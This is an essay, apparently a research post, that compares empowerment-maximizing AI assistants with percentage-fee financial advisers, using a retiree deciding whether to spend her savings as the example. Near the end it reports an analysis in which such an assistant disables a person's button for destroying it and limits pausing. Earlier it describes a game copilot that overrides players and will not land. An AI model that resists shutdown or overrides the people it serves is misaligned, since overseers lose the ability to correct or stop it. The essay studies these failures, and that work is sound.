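The conversion argument is stronger. Cannell says that money spent on an evening with friends mostly turns financial power into social power. Suppose the woman spends her 4 units on a dinner where she makes a friend who will drive her to appointments whenever she asks. She can still reach five balances, and with each she can choose whether to have a ride. That makes ten situations, or 3.32 bits, up from 3.17 before the dinner. An option-maximizing assistant that took the friendship into account would therefore recommend the dinner.

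But the same assistant would value the dinner only for the rides. Cannell accepts that some spending converts into nothing, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone. Likewise, a retiree may visit her dying sister for the last time and find that the trip matters more to her than anything else she does that year, even though it leaves her with fewer options.

Learned values could make up for this if the assistant added the value of the visit to the score and recommended going when that value exceeded the loss of options. In the example, the meal lowers the score by 0.85 bits a year, or 2.54 bits over three years without discounting, so someone has to decide how many bits a good meal is worth. Cannell thinks short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones. That seems plausible for meals, but the hard cases for retirees involve both, such as whether a woman would rather see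 her sister now or have $5,000 more for nursing care at 90. An assistant that could answer that would already know most of the preferences that maximizing empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary to learn.

### A copilot that would not land

Zhao's evidence came from an experiment with a computer game. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained a software copilot to help people play Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The copilot couldn't see the flags. It saw the player's last 20 inputs and the state of the lander, and could override the player's controls. Its reward was

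reward = game reward + c × empowerment

The game reward depended on landing at the right place. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers approximated it by simulating ten random continuations from the lander's current state and measuring how widely the final positions varied.

With c set to 0.001, the copilot raised players' landing rate to 33%, from 17% with a copilot trained only on the game reward. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each copilot. The one with the empowerment term slowed and steadied the craft, which let players steer it to the flags. In simulations, the term helped an erratic pilot far more than one who was slow to change course, for whom it made little difference.

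The researchers tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Du and colleagues describe this as putting too much weight on stability. Zhao's explanation is that a lander loses options as it approaches the ground, so a copilot that values options keeps it in the air even when the player wants to land.

Cannell replied that machine-learning systems often fail with badly chosen settings, and that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the lander had limited fuel, running out meant death, and a safe landing led to years of further missions, then landing would maximize empowerment. Zhao was not persuaded and concluded that empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization".

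Cannell is probably right about the lander, but the reply doesn't carry over well to savings. The lander burns fuel by hovering, and landing would open up years of missions. A retiree's savings usually grow if she leaves them alone, and a trip at 70 would mostly leave her with memories and less money. She may be too frail to travel at 85, but going now wouldn't prevent that, and staying home would leave her with more money. An assistant that counted only her remaining options would therefore advise her to stay home.

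The experiment also shows why developers find empowerment attractive. In a simpler test, Du and colleagues surrounded a simulated person with four heavy blocks, which an assistant could move. An assistant that guessed the person's destination from a list succeeded in 55% of trials when the list omitted the true destination, while one that maximized the person's options succeeded every time. But when the list was short and included the right destination, guessing also worked every time and took about half as many steps. Maximizing options is most useful when a helper doesn't know what someone wants, but a financial adviser can usually ask clients what they want.

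### Options kept and options used

Some versions of empowerment don't reward leaving options unused. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "being in control" from "actively exerting control". A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has potential empowerment, the kind Klyubin and colleagues defined, because many routes are available. Effective empowerment measures how much a person's actual behavior influences what happens, so to have it the hiker must set off down one trail or another.

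The woman who never touches her 8 units has 3.17 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment, because she does the same thing whatever happens. If she were equally likely to spend nothing or 4 units, she would have 1 bit of effective empowerment. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would have no reason to protect a balance that nobody would ever use. But effective empowerment measures variety rather than satisfaction, so a woman who spends 4 units on her sister every summer also scores zero.

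The most practical assistant of this kind so far writes code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete the predictable part of a program and stop where the next step becomes hard to predict, because the programmer probably has a decision to make there. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to a standard assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often.

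This assistant shows no sign of accumulation bias, and its training gives it little reason to develop one. It learns how much routine work to do before handing over to the programmer, and it never evaluates whether the programmer should leave a decision open. The equivalent for a retiree would be an assistant that fills in her tax forms, works out what she can afford and then stops. Like a flat fee for advice, this would do little for a thrifty client who never brings up spending.

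### Counting goals instead of situations

Empowerment also counts options that nobody could want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer giving a person broad influence over irrelevant details to letting her achieve every goal she might have. Suppose one account lets a retiree arrange her money in 1,024 portfolios but make no withdrawals this year, while another lets her choose among four things she might like to do. The first account scores 10 bits of empowerment and the second scores 2.

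Ji and colleagues reach a compatible result. They prove that in simple environments, a person with high empowerment can adapt well to goals she doesn't yet have, provided that her goals are equally likely to point in any direction. But high empowerment can be of no help when some goals are much more likely than others, as they are for most people by 80, when their wishes are fairly settled.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose to count attainable goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, they define her capability C(g) as follows:

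- If the goal is already achieved, C(g) = 1.
- Otherwise, C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) at the next step, where γ is slightly below 1.

Her power is then log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals. The suggested ζ of 2 favors a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. The assistant considers each goal separately and predicts how well she would do if she pursued it, allowing for her mistakes. It forms no belief about which goals she actually has.

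This changes the advice for a retiree. Suppose she has four possible goals: visiting her sister, replacing her car, renovating her kitchen and keeping some savings. She could achieve any of the first three within a year, and she has already met the fourth. With a γ of 0.9, each of the first three contributes 0.9² = 0.81.

| Situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She knows she can afford the visit | 3.43 | 1.78 bits |
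| She wrongly thinks she can't afford the visit | 2.62 | 1.39 bits |
| She has made the visit and can still afford the rest | 3.62 | 1.86 bits |
| She has made the visit and it took all her savings | 1.00 | 0 bits |

The assistant would gain 0.39 bits by correcting her mistake, but one that maximized ordinary empowerment would gain nothing, because that measure already includes everything she could do, whether or not she knows she can. Cannell notes the same flaw. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive count would treat us as already having the money. An assistant that used this count would have the same reason to stay silent as the adviser who never tells a thrifty client how much she can afford to spend.

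The visit itself raises the retiree's power if she has plenty of money, because a goal she has achieved counts in full while one she hasn't achieved yet is discounted. If it takes all her money, it lowers her power to zero. So this assistant would encourage a rich retiree to go and a poor one to wait, which is roughly what a good planner would do.

But the result depends on the list of goals. If the list also includes "still has the whole million", the visit rules that goal out for good, and her power falls from 2.15 bits to 1.86 even though she can afford everything else. A list with many goals about account balances and few about people would bring back accumulation bias. Heitzig and Potham recognize this kind of distortion and suggest, as one alternative, treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which for savings could mean a separate goal for every balance.

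### An order to spend

If the retiree tells the assistant to book the trip, Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey in the end, since she could not attain a goal that it always blocked. It might ask her to confirm first, because she may have given the order by mistake and because she can still change her mind while it waits.

A simple example shows how often an assistant should ask for confirmation. A person wants one of two things and makes a mistake 10% of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, her discounted chance of getting the right one is about 89% if the assistant acts at once, 96.4% if it asks her to confirm once, and 95.8% if it asks twice. One confirmation is therefore best in this case, and it is unlikely to bother someone planning an expensive trip.

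This calculation covers only the first reason for asking, because it assumes an assistant that values only the person's current power. An assistant that also valued her later options might ask more often, since every delay leaves her with a choice. The calculation also assumes that the assistant has committed in advance to acting once she confirms. Without that commitment, it would have to decide again at the moment of booking, when going ahead would reduce her options and asking one more question would do almost no harm. Heitzig and Potham show that such an assistant would often choose to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. For a retiree, a commitment to carry out confirmed withdrawals is therefore as important as how the assistant counts her goals.

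The assistant has a reason to tell her what she can afford, and sometimes to encourage her to use the money. When a purchase would rule out other goals, the assistant would make it on her orders but would have no reason to suggest it, even if that purchase is the one thing she wants.

### The adviser and the assistant

| | Adviser who charges 1% of assets | Assistant that maximizes empowerment | Assistant that maximizes attainable goals |
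|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits from a higher score | The adviser | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |
| What counts | Dollars in the account | Situations the person could bring about | Goals the person could achieve |
| A $50,000 trip, from $1 million | −$500 a year | −0.07 bits at every later date | Depends on the list of goals |
| The person's death | Ends the fee, unless heirs keep the account | Sets the score to zero | Ends her part of the score; other people's continue |
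| Leaving | She can move her account | Depends on the design | She can usually pause it, but it may prevent her from destroying it |

Financial advisers weigh their fees against professional duty, reputation and often real concern for the client, so researchers have to ask whether the fees affect their advice. An assistant that truly maximized human options would have no other motive, and its advice would follow from that objective. In practice, training produces systems that pursue their objectives only approximately, so developers would still have to test what the assistant recommends.

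The third row assumes that the assistant counts every whole-dollar balance as a separate situation. Because empowerment is a logarithm, the loss depends on the share of her money that she spends. The same $50,000 trip would reduce empowerment by 0.58 bits for the retiree with $150,000, about eight times the loss for the millionaire, while an adviser would lose $500 a year in either case. If the score also includes learned values, the assistant would therefore object much less to spending by the rich than to spending by people who might run out of money. An assistant that maximized only empowerment would oppose both trips, because both reduce it.

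Salge and colleagues equate having no empowerment with being dead, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would readily spend money on treatment that keeps the retiree alive. It would have no similar reason to help her enjoy her money before she dies. Even if it knew the date of her death, it would favor keeping the balance high until then, because leaving money unspent would not lower its score. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could weight a person's future power by life expectancy. Like discounting, this makes later losses smaller without turning them into gains.

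The picture changes when the assistant counts other people. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power in a way that gives most weight to those who have least:

total power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × each person's power)

With a ξ of 1, a mother with 5 bits and a daughter with 1 bit have a total of 0.91. If the mother gives up 1 bit so that her daughter gains 1, the total rises to 1.68. An asset-based fee discourages such gifts, but this assistant might suggest one. It might also favor an expensive holiday because the money goes to hotel staff who have less than the retiree, but her enjoyment would not directly count.

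An AI assistant could be harder to leave than a financial adviser. A client who dislikes her adviser's caution can take her money elsewhere. Heitzig and Potham analyze an assistant that controls whether a person can use two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. In most of the cases they consider, the assistant leaves the pause button working but disables the other, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. In one simulation, where the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without, it allows pausing only if she is less than about 9% likely to pause it at each opportunity. A developer can keep the buttons out of the assistant's control, but the assistant's objective doesn't favor that arrangement.

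### Which remedies have a counterpart

The flat fee is the hardest of the financial reforms to copy. An adviser on fixed pay may still do good work out of professional pride, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed, but an assistant learns nothing from a training score that stays the same whatever it does. A developer who stops rewarding the assistant for increasing human options therefore has to reward something else.

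A lower percentage fee is easier to carry over to an AI assistant, by giving empowerment less weight. The lunar-lander copilot worked well when its designers gave empowerment a small weight and also rewarded landing. Heitzig and Potham instead have the assistant pick each action with a probability proportional to 2^(b × score), so it favors higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest. The value of b sets how strictly it maximizes. If the $50,000 trip scores 0.07 bits less than staying home, an assistant with a b of 1 would recommend the trip about 95% as often as staying home. With a b of 50, it would do so only about 8% as often. Heitzig and Potham prefer moderate values of b because any measure of power will probably miss something important.

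Developers could also make preserving options a constraint and let the assistant pursue the person's own aims within it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rule that total human power must not decline in the long run. A rule against any decline in one retiree's savings would be worse than a percentage fee, because it would forbid drawdown altogether. A fixed minimum would work better. If the woman with 8 units had to keep at least 2 bits, she would have to hold back 3 units and could spend the other 5 as she liked. A retiree who sets aside money for nursing care follows much the same rule.

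Developers can disclose an assistant's objective, as advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. But the phrase "keeps your options open" may reassure users, as the wording of the SEC's draft form may have reassured investors. It could be more useful for the developer to make the assistant present a spending plan every year unless the user declines, which would at least bring up the subject.

The remedy closest to good financial planning is to let the assistant learn what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham describe a version that starts with no assumptions about the person's goals and gives more weight to some as it observes her. Suppose the retiree can afford only one of her three plans, and the assistant puts no weight on keeping savings for their own sake. With the same γ of 0.9 and ζ of 2, it would favor the visit to her sister only once it was more than 81% sure she cared about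 that plan rather than the others. It could become that sure slowly by watching her, or immediately if she told it.
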